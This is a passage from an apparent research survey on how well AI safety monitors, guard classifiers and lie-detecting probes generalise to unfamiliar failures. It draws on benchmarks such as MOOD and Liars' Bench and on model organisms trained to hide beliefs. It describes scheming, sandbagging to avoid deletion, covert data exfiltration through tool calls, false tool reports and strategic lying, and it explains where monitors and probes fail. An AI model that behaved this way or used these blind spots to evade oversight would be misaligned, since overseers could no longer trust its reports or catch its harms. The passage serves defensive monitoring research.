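The mix explains only a small part of the fall for the three best models. They missed most of the new attacks, and after correcting for the mix, the shortfall is still between 31 and 49 points. The correction slightly understates this shortfall, because the overall rates already include the new prompts.

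A small generalisation gap doesn't show that a guard model is accurate, since random guessing would have no gap. Young argues that generalisation should be the main measure of a guard model, and that a model with a small gap, such as Granite Guardian 3.2, may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, but the table doesn't support this. Over the whole test, Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 50% of harmful prompts and 34% of harmless ones, which is not much better than chance. It did beat Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, but a program that flagged everything would have scored 93% there. Effective robustness can mislead in the same way as the generalisation gap.

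The best models may have fallen so far because they had trained on the public prompts, or because the new prompts are harder for any classifier, even one that has seen neither set. Young acknowledges that the test can't separate these explanations. It didn't include a prompted general model for comparison. If a strong one had also failed, that would point to harder prompts. With 145 prompts, the scores are uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

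In a side experiment, Young gave five of the guard models the same test with seven different prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but that of ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model from Google, ranged from 49% to 69%. A fine-tuned classifier can therefore still be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. Two of the ten models sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of their responses.

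### A small trained model and a large prompted one

The largest recent contrast between prompted and fine-tuned classifiers comes from a public contest, PAN 2026. One task was to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning was unsafe, given the user's request. The organisers made the test data very different from the training data. The training examples had 40 to 56 steps of reasoning in a single language, while the test examples averaged 5 steps and came in more than 15 languages.

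*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports F1 scores for several systems, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. These scores depend less on class balance than accuracy does. The validation data resembled the training data.

| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
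| Five prompted models together | not reported | 0.551 |
| Prompted Claude, with a search for refusals | not reported | 0.640 |
| Combination of prompted systems | not reported | 0.660 |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model from 2020, lost almost half its score. It did worse on the test than the word-frequency classifier but better than the decision trees, which had also been the weakest of the three trained classifiers on validation. Validation on familiar data therefore identified the weakest classifier, but it did not show which of the other two would do best on the test or how far both their scores would fall. These results are less extreme than Condrey's claims that such validation is worse than useless here and that the model with the highest validation score had the lowest test score.

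The prompted systems did better on the test, but several differences could explain this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a far larger and newer model than XLM-RoBERTa, and it had an easier question to answer. Condrey asked it only whether the user's request was harmful, then searched the reasoning for refusals with more than 100 hand-written patterns in 22 languages. The system labelled an example unsafe if Claude judged the request harmful and the search found no refusal. Much of the system's robustness may come from dividing the task this way, because Claude does not have to interpret the reasoning.

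The prompted systems have no validation scores, so we can't tell whether their scores fell less than the trained systems' did or would have been about 0.65 on familiar data too. Of these systems, the prompted ones are still the better choice for an operator with such data. But even the best of the seven teams in the contest scored only 0.75 on the test, less than XLM-RoBERTa had scored on validation.

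## What happens when the failure is of a kind the classifier never saw?

A classifier trained on harmful requests can miss almost every case of a different failure, such as an assistant lying about what it has just done. The most direct evidence comes from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for which Feng and colleagues trained guard models on one narrow dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset didn't include. A guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of familiar failures but only 31% of unfamiliar ones on average. Adding detectors of unfamiliar input raised the 31% to 39%, but the combined monitor also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

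### Keeping the failures unfamiliar

Outsiders can't tell which failures are new to a released guard model, so Feng and colleagues trained their own. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model answer them with a chosen level of harmful intent. Another model graded the answers, and they used its grades to label each conversation safe or unsafe. Four of the seven test sets contain unusual prompts, and the other three contain unusual responses to ordinary prompts.

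Testing a classifier on unfamiliar failures requires keeping those kinds of failure out of its training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this error raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911.

Feng and colleagues checked MOOD for such leaks by giving a language model a written description of each failure and having it look for matches. It found them in 93% to 100% of the test conversations, depending on the failure, and in very few training conversations. The main exception was controlling behaviour, where an assistant steers users into harming themselves or their interests. The language model found matches for it in 7.8% of the guard model's training sample. Most of these matches were probably mistakes, but the guard model also caught controlling behaviour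 more often than any other failure, so it may be less new to the guard model than the others.

### Trained and prompted monitors on the same base model

The table shows recall for two monitors built from Gemma 2 9B. At its threshold, each monitor flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set.

| Failure | Example | Guard model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
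| Familiar harm | Ranking countries by intelligence | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Controlling behaviour | Telling a user to lie and make a scene to get a refund | 82.7% | 13.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Lavish praise for a question about skipping a check on spark plugs | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a coded question about sabotaging an aircraft | 46.3% | 33.2% |
| Scheming | Planning in written reasoning to harm the user, then giving kind-sounding advice | 37.1% | 10.7% |
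| Hidden tool use | Emailing a user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| False reports about tools | Announcing a new playlist after the attempt to create it failed | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | Writing a web page that lets visitors tamper with its database | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | | 31.3% | 13.6% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 18.2% for the prompted one. Those averages match the table only if they include the familiar set as an eighth test set, so they understate the performance loss on new failures.

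The guard model did best at detecting controlling behaviour, where the response usually contains bad advice in plain words, much like the harmful answers in its training data. It caught almost nothing when the harm was in a tool call or a line of code. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the guard model probably learned to treat them as a sign of safety.

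The prompted model began as the same pretrained model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow general instructions, without specialised safety data, then gave it a written constitution and asked it to rate each conversation's compliance from 0 to 100. It did badly even on familiar harm because it occasionally gave very low scores to harmless conversations. If 30 of the 2,160 harmless conversations scored 5 or less, for example, flagging everything up to 5 would produce a false positive rate of 1.4%. That is too high, so the threshold would have to be lower, and a harmful conversation that scored 10 would get through.

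With the other five base models, the same method caught nothing, not even familiar harm. Tied scores are a likely reason. If 30 harmless conversations all score exactly 0, any threshold that flags the harmful conversations scoring 0 also flags those 30 and exceeds the 1% limit. A model with zero recall may therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless conversations. Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model, caught nothing with this score, but it caught 67.5% of familiar harm when the researchers instead asked how certain it was about a conversation's alignment and flagged the least certain cases.

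The prompted Gemma model's score fell less than the guard model's on new kinds of failure, but only because it started lower. However, it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, compared with the guard model's 2.8%, perhaps because it had not been trained on labels that marked tool calls as safe.

### What this says about stronger prompted models

MOOD gives little evidence about how a much stronger prompted model would perform. Its prompted monitors are open models from 2024 with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers did the instruction training themselves, because a released chat model would have come with unknown safety training, which the benchmark was built to exclude.

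The leakage check suggests that a capable model can find these failures once somebody describes them. This is easier than monitoring, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the failures. Some descriptions also match harmless conversations. For example, the description of false reports about tools fits any conversation in which a tool call returns an error, even if the assistant acknowledges the error.

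Reports from companies are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others. The monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts over five months, but nobody knows how many failures both it and the employees missed.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 prompted models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. The open models missed more misbehaviour than the proprietary ones, so MOOD's results for open models may understate what the best prompted monitors can do. *AutoMonitor-Bench* also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 examples to test whether training on known, easily produced misbehaviour would help it detect subtler kinds. As in MOOD, the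 training did not reliably carry over. The improvement was largely limited to misbehaviour similar to the training examples.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is harmful, while a detector of unfamiliar input estimates how much the conversation differs from the training data, so the detector needs no examples of harm. Feng and colleagues tested several such detectors, and the two most useful were based on perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

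Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens) )

The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict safe training conversations, so text unlike those conversations should get a higher perplexity. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a short anomaly hardly changes it. If every token in a 200-token conversation has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If five of those tokens announce a playlist that doesn't exist and each have probability 0.001, the perplexity rises to 2.3. If 100 of the tokens are flattery instead and each have probability 0.1, it rises to 4.5. In MOOD, perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with lies about tools.

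Perplexity has a longer record of failing to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles. The model had lower perplexity on a different news collection than on the one it was trained on.

Mahalanobis distance uses a model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation, then computed their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*. The distance of a new conversation with activations *h* is

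*D* = √( (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*) )

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a change of 5 in the first alone gives a distance of 0.5, while the same change in the second alone gives a distance of 5. This adjustment matters a great deal for text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Mahalanobis distance was far better than ordinary distance at recognising requests that a dialogue system wasn't built to handle.

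Feng and colleagues add the detector's score to the guard model's:

combined score = guard score + λ · detector score

They choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate, so they don't use the unfamiliar failures to choose it. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary harmless conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 2 and passes. The playlist lie might have a guard score of −3, which looks safe, but a distance of 90 would raise its combined score to 6, so the monitor would flag it.

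The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the share of 500 harmless Swahili conversations that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Average reported in the paper | Unfamiliar failures only | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |
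| Guard + prompted model's uncertainty | 41.2% | 34.0% | 1.1% |

Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Adding both detectors raised recall on jailbreaks from 46% to 70% and on scheming from 37% to 51%, but recall on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stayed below 3%. An ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models did no better than a single model because the five made much the same mistakes.

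The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Mahalanobis distance added about 1 point to the reported average at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 12 points at 2%.

### Why a detector can miss a new failure

Mahalanobis distance only works if the model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier often discards the features that would reveal this difference. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because features that separate cats from trucks don't separate cats from dogs. Similarly, training a guard model to recognise harmful advice doesn't reward features that separate secure from insecure code.

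Even when the useful features survive, someone still has to find them among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the activations of ImageNet classifiers, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they needed unfamiliar examples to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

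MOOD's activations show a similar problem. In the guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lie mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour also lie along this line, so they don't look unusual. Insecure code and tool deception lie further from it, and Feng and colleagues point out that Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative improvements on these two. The absolute improvements were tiny, however; recall on insecure code, for example, rose from 0% to 3.2%.

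### The cost in false alarms

The monitor can flag a harmless conversation because it is unfamiliar. In the worked example, a Swahili conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 95 gets a combined score of 5.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model classifies it as safe. The 1% limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this because it covers only familiar conversations.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed the same. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. That seems right for a language, which is easy to identify and collect, but it is less clear for the many small differences between test data and real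 traffic, which developers would first have to notice. MOOD also contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the 20 examples made harm in Swahili harder to detect.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a more elaborate detector. A single Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal data forms one cluster, which *Rainproof* (2022) had shown to be false for models that generate text. The newer detector therefore sorts safe examples into many clusters and measures how far a new example lies from the nearest one. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, one version caught between 26% and 68% of harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate, while a probe trained on labelled harm caught more than 90%.

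On two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data, false positive rates ranged from 12% to 92% across models. Adjusting the scores within each cluster lowered these rates to 4.1% or less. But the adjustment used 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the harmful data, so the lower rates don't measure how the detector performs on unfamiliar harmless text or without examples of harm.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) seems to contradict the Swahili result. Its detector learned only from safe English text, yet its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages. However, the harmful texts came from a multilingual benchmark, while the safe ones came from the researchers' own held-out data. A program that flagged all non-English text could do very well on this test. The detector's AUROC was also 0.98 on English, so it recognises more than language, but the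 test doesn't show whether it would allow a harmless conversation in German or Japanese.

### More varied training data

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises to the rest. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding MOOD's test sets to the training data. Some of the failures resemble each other, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For instance, training on hidden tool use raised recall on false reports about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

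They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union", they trained a separate guard model on each of the other six failures and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model on all six failures. Both methods benefit from similar failures in the training data, so a higher all-but-one score would suggest that variety itself helps. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B.

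| Held-out failure | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Varied training data clearly helped with scheming, where all-but-one beat the union on all six base models. It also helped with hidden tool use here, but not on the two larger Qwen models. For most other failures, it made little difference or did worse than the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

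The comparison somewhat favors the union, however, because each of its six models is allowed to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. Together they can flag up to 6%, while the single all-but-one model is allowed to flag only 1%. Some of the union's wins may come from this larger allowance.

Training on varied data also caught more unfamiliar failures than adding detectors did. All-but-one training caught 51.8% on average, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Much of that lead comes from the two similar kinds of tool deception. Without them, the lead shrinks to 4 points, 58.3% against 54.3%. The detectors do slightly better on sycophancy and controlling behaviour, and clearly better on jailbreaks. Unlike the detectors, varied training requires labelled examples of six other kinds of failure.

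### Larger models

Larger guard models did better on unfamiliar failures, but not by much. On Qwen2.5, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters raised average recall on the seven failures from 21.5% to 28.5%. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised it to 29.9%, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter model achieved alone. The paper's own averages for these last two setups are 36.7% and 36.0%, respectively.

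The small combination leads mainly because it caught 43% of scheming, while the large guard model caught 25%. The small guard model caught 36% without the detector, so detecting unfamiliar input explains only part of the difference. The large model was better at recognising controlling behaviour (86% to 74%).

Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue in production systems. In their Gemma models with both detectors, however, average recall on unfamiliar failures rose from 27.4% at 2 billion parameters to 39.2% at 9 billion, then fell to 33.3% at 27 billion. They used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones. Without the more varied training data, even the largest models caught less than 8% of either kind of tool deception and less than 4% of insecure code, with or without detectors.

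## Do lie detectors recognise new kinds of lies?

Detectors trained on some kinds of lie usually do much worse on others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models on half of their lie types. The models recognised those types almost perfectly but did little better on the other half than they had before training. A much larger model did far better with only a prompt. The result is hard to interpret because researchers can't be sure which statements in their data are lies, a problem that affects almost every lie-detection experiment.

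### Why lies are hard to label

People can usually judge from the text alone whether a reply is harmful. Whether it is a lie also depends on what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot blames a medicine recall on faulty packaging when the real reason was contamination. The same text is a lie if the model knows about the contamination and a mistake if it doesn't.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. They give several reasons why apparent examples may not qualify.

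Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead whenever it feels threatened, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's representation of what its target believes and see whether its behaviour changes too.

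Roleplay causes a different problem, because a model that says false things in character may not be lying, just as an actor on stage isn't. Chatbots rarely deceive by default, so researchers often give them a character with something to hide. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

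A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is false but sincere.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Known falsehoods are easier to produce, but a researcher still has to establish what the model believes. Researchers can also label lies using the model's written reasoning, which often states a plan to deceive. That works for current models, but a detector tested only on such cases might recognise deception only when the model has spelled it out. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

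### Training on half the lie types

Hopkins and colleagues defined a lie broadly, as a false statement that the model knows to be false. They built 12 settings that push open models to lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role, and look for a contradiction.
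3. Ask "Are you sure?" to see whether the model sticks to its answer.
4. Give the candidate lies to GPT-5, along with the correct answers and other background information, to remove borderline cases.

The table gives examples of the settings.

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | A model acting as a family's press officer denies a criminal conviction that it reports correctly when asked neutrally |
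| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | A chess model, told that a rating above 1,200 will lead to its deletion, picks a weak move and repeats it when challenged |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A model picks an answer because a star marks it, then gives a scientific reason for the choice |
| Sycophancy | A model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Roleplay | A drug company's spokesperson blames packaging for a recall over contamination |

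Every model tested lied in more than 76% of sandbagging cases but in less than about 32% of cases in the sycophancy settings.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to answer in a single token whether a transcript contained a lie. Each model trained for five passes on about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. AUROC on the lie types in the training data rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, and more training did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Combining more datasets did not improve performance on new types either, although Martin and Roger report cross-domain training that transferred to other monitoring tasks.

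How well detectors recognised new kinds of lies depended on how similar those lies looked to the ones in training. Training on one form of sycophancy helped with other forms. Training on false denials of an ability with ASCII text helped with chess sandbagging, in which the model also pretends to be less able than it is. Training on other types of lies hardly helped with sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

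For comparison, Hopkins and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, using four prompts. In two, they asked the model "Did you lie?" about its own reply. In the other two, they presented the transcript as another AI's work and asked whether that AI had lied. One prompt of each kind included a detailed rubric. Asking about another AI worked better at every model size, perhaps because a model playing a character stays in character when questioned directly. Small models did about as well as chance. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99.

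### Possible reasons for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested directly. One is that the model may have no information about why it gave an answer. When it follows a star and then writes a scientific justification, the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence. If so, answering "Did you lie?" requires information the model doesn't have, and training on the answers can't supply it. The better results with another AI's transcript fit this explanation, because that task needs no self-knowledge. But this explanation can't account for the factual lies, where the model had stated the truth moments earlier in a neutral conversation.

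Some of the labelled lies may also be automatic reactions to how a question is worded, especially when the model is unsure of its answer. This is especially likely for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message. When GPT-5 checked the self-sycophancy labels, 46% were unstable. A detector trained on such data may learn only to recognise agreement.

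The pressure may instead have changed the model's beliefs, as Smith and colleagues warned. A model playing a spokesperson may hold the spokesperson's view of the recall during that conversation. Labelling its statements as lies would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to detect a change of context.

Under each explanation, a detector can score highly on familiar lies by learning the features of a particular setting. A classifier could easily separate the published pairs of honest and lying examples without using any information about whether their statements are true. Only the lying chess model's prompt contains a rating limit and a threat, and the star appears only in the example where the model lies about its reasoning.

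### Did prompting beat fine-tuning?

Qwen3-235B has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Gemma model in the experiment, so its lead is weak evidence about prompting itself. Prompting and fine-tuning perform much more similarly when the model is the same. Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.70 to 0.75 on new lie types, within prompted Gemma's range of 0.46 to 0.80. Fine-tuning therefore helped a little on average, and choosing a better prompt might have helped as much. Experiments with larger models such as Qwen3-235B were inconclusive, partly because the prompted version already scored so high that fine-tuning could improve it only slightly.

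The labels are a more serious concern. At first, they came from signals such as a change of answer after a hint. Since models sometimes change their answers at random, many responses were wrongly labelled sycophantic. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges because it agreed most often with a human annotator, but that test used at most ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten sycophancy cases, eight of ten factual cases and six of ten game cases. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 44% to 97%.

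A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, at random and equally often for lies and truths. Now take a detector that always recognises real lies, and compare one example labelled "lie" with one labelled "truth". The detector ranks them as the labels say if both labels are right, and does so half the time if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, it ranks them the other way round. Measured against these labels, its score is

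AUROC = (1 − *e*)² + ½ · 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*

With 20% wrong labels, a perfect lie detector would score only 0.80. So for Qwen3-235B to score 0.98 or more, either almost all the labels must be right, or Qwen must tend to make the same mistakes as GPT-5. Hopkins and colleagues did not test the second possibility, but it is plausible because one of the detector prompts reuses the instructions and definitions that GPT-5 received as a labeller. Under these rules, evasions and half-truths count as lies and the judge should not infer intent. Two capable chat models may well apply such rules in the same way. Fine-tuned Gemma could also learn GPT-5's labelling patterns, but only for the lie types in its training data.

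Some transcripts also reveal the answer, because the system prompt in the debate settings openly instructs the model to lie. Hopkins and colleagues admit that these cases are trivial for a monitor that can read the system prompt. Their simpler prompt about another AI leaves out system messages, so only the other formats give monitors this advantage.

The study is better evidence about fine-tuned detectors than about which method to choose. Wrong labels could explain part of the drop from 0.95 to about 0.72, but a detector that had learned to recognise lies in general should not have failed so completely on sandbagging.

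### Detectors that rank lies backwards

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) showed that detectors often fail on new lies. It contains lies and honest replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what it lies about. Detectors systematically failed on some types, especially where a reader could not tell from the transcript that the model was lying. For example, a model that knows a user's gender may deny knowing it.

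In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later used this data to test how well probes transfer to new types of lies. They trained the probes on replies from models instructed to deceive the user about simple facts. With the most training data and full access to the model's layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on lies of the same type and 0.67 on new types. Training on more transcripts raised AUROC on familiar lies, but beyond about 560 transcripts it lowered AUROC on new types by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. An auditor who tested only familiar lies would therefore have kept collecting data that made the probe worse at detecting new types.

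The probes transferred best to lies told under similar instructions. In the "convincing game", the system prompt can tell the model to persuade the user of something false about itself. The Llama 3.3 probe scored only 0.18 lower on these lies than on familiar ones, but it scored no better than chance when the model gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

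Some probes do much worse than chance. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes whose training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe at two depths of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. For the last column, the researchers trained a probe on half the examples of each type and tested it on the other half.

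| Type of lie | One fifth of the way through the model | Two thirds of the way | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself (convincing game) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the honest reply gets the higher lie score 87% of the time. Reversing the probe would raise its AUROC on denials of hazardous knowledge to 0.87 but lower its AUROC on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16. The last column suggests that the model's activations contain enough information to separate most of these lies from honest replies, although the probe in that column had an easier task because it read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

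Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together. Training on the mixture was never best for any of the four lie types, and at the earlier layer it gave the lowest average. The experiment used only two layers and no significance tests, so small differences mean little. But like the Gemma experiment, it does not support the idea that training on more varied lies is enough to produce a general detector.

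Wrong labels may account for some of these poor scores. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to check the hazardous multiple-choice questions behind one part of Liars' Bench. After spot checks, they suspect that about a third of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. In the Llama 3.3 transcripts, the checker disagreed with the key in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. If the key is wrong, a model that abandons the "correct" answer under pressure may have switched to a better one. This may partly explain why even a probe trained on these lies reached only 0.82.

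### Probes that follow obedience instead of truth

Random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.13. A detector can score that low if it relies on a shortcut that leads it to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found evidence that detectors take one such shortcut by relying on whether the reply obeys an instruction.

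Researchers had three language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate the true and false replies among the resulting 8,916 using only the prompt, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both true and false replies follow the persona prompt.

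Another test separates telling the truth from following instructions. The model receives a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. The table shows the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3.

| Probe | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
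|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (RepE) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. The probe's score fell sharply once both replies had the same prompt. Seven of the eight earlier probes in the study scored below chance on the obedience test, and the eighth gave reversed results on several other tests. The probe trained on DolusChat worked on the personas, possibly because that dataset pairs honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, but it still ranked almost every obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth.

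The persona results depend on Von Klinski and colleagues' definition of a lie as a reply that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. If the persona has its own beliefs, the flat-earther arguably lies when it calls the Earth round, and a score of 0.33 would be partly correct. But the researchers also tested personas that privately held a false belief and had no instructions to express it, and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.99 for truth. The probe's low score on the obedience test makes obedience a better explanation than the persona's beliefs.

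Obedience might also explain the backwards scores on hazardous knowledge, though neither paper tests this. A model that denies knowing how to do something dangerous is lying, but it is also doing what safety training rewards. A probe that treats compliance as honesty would score the denial as true.

The new probe's advantage came mainly from its training data. The researchers combined ordinary true and false statements with questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by their truth. They designed this data to remove the shortcuts in their tests, so perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The persona results are more informative because no personas appeared in training, and the probe stayed above 0.90 on all three language models. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience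 test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 on personas with the same prompt.

### Models trained to lie

Most of the lies discussed so far came from models that were prompted to lie or had a reason to. A model that has learned in training to hide something is more worrying. Researchers study this with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat it without any belief about it. They surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One model, trained to secretly believe that the user is a woman, assumed that the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

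Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each one writes its secret in its reasoning but denies it in its reply. For instance, a model writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, translates her sentence into French with feminine endings, and then replies that it has no information about her gender. The researchers discarded any lie if the reasoning did not show the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. The models with a gender secret used their belief in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the Qwen version, and those trained to fail at mathematics reasoned about failing in 94%.

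The study compares four detectors.

- The judge is a prompted model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and reply but not its system prompt. It grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counts as a flag.
- The Apollo probe is an existing design, trained on activations from factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe trains on lies about the location of cities.
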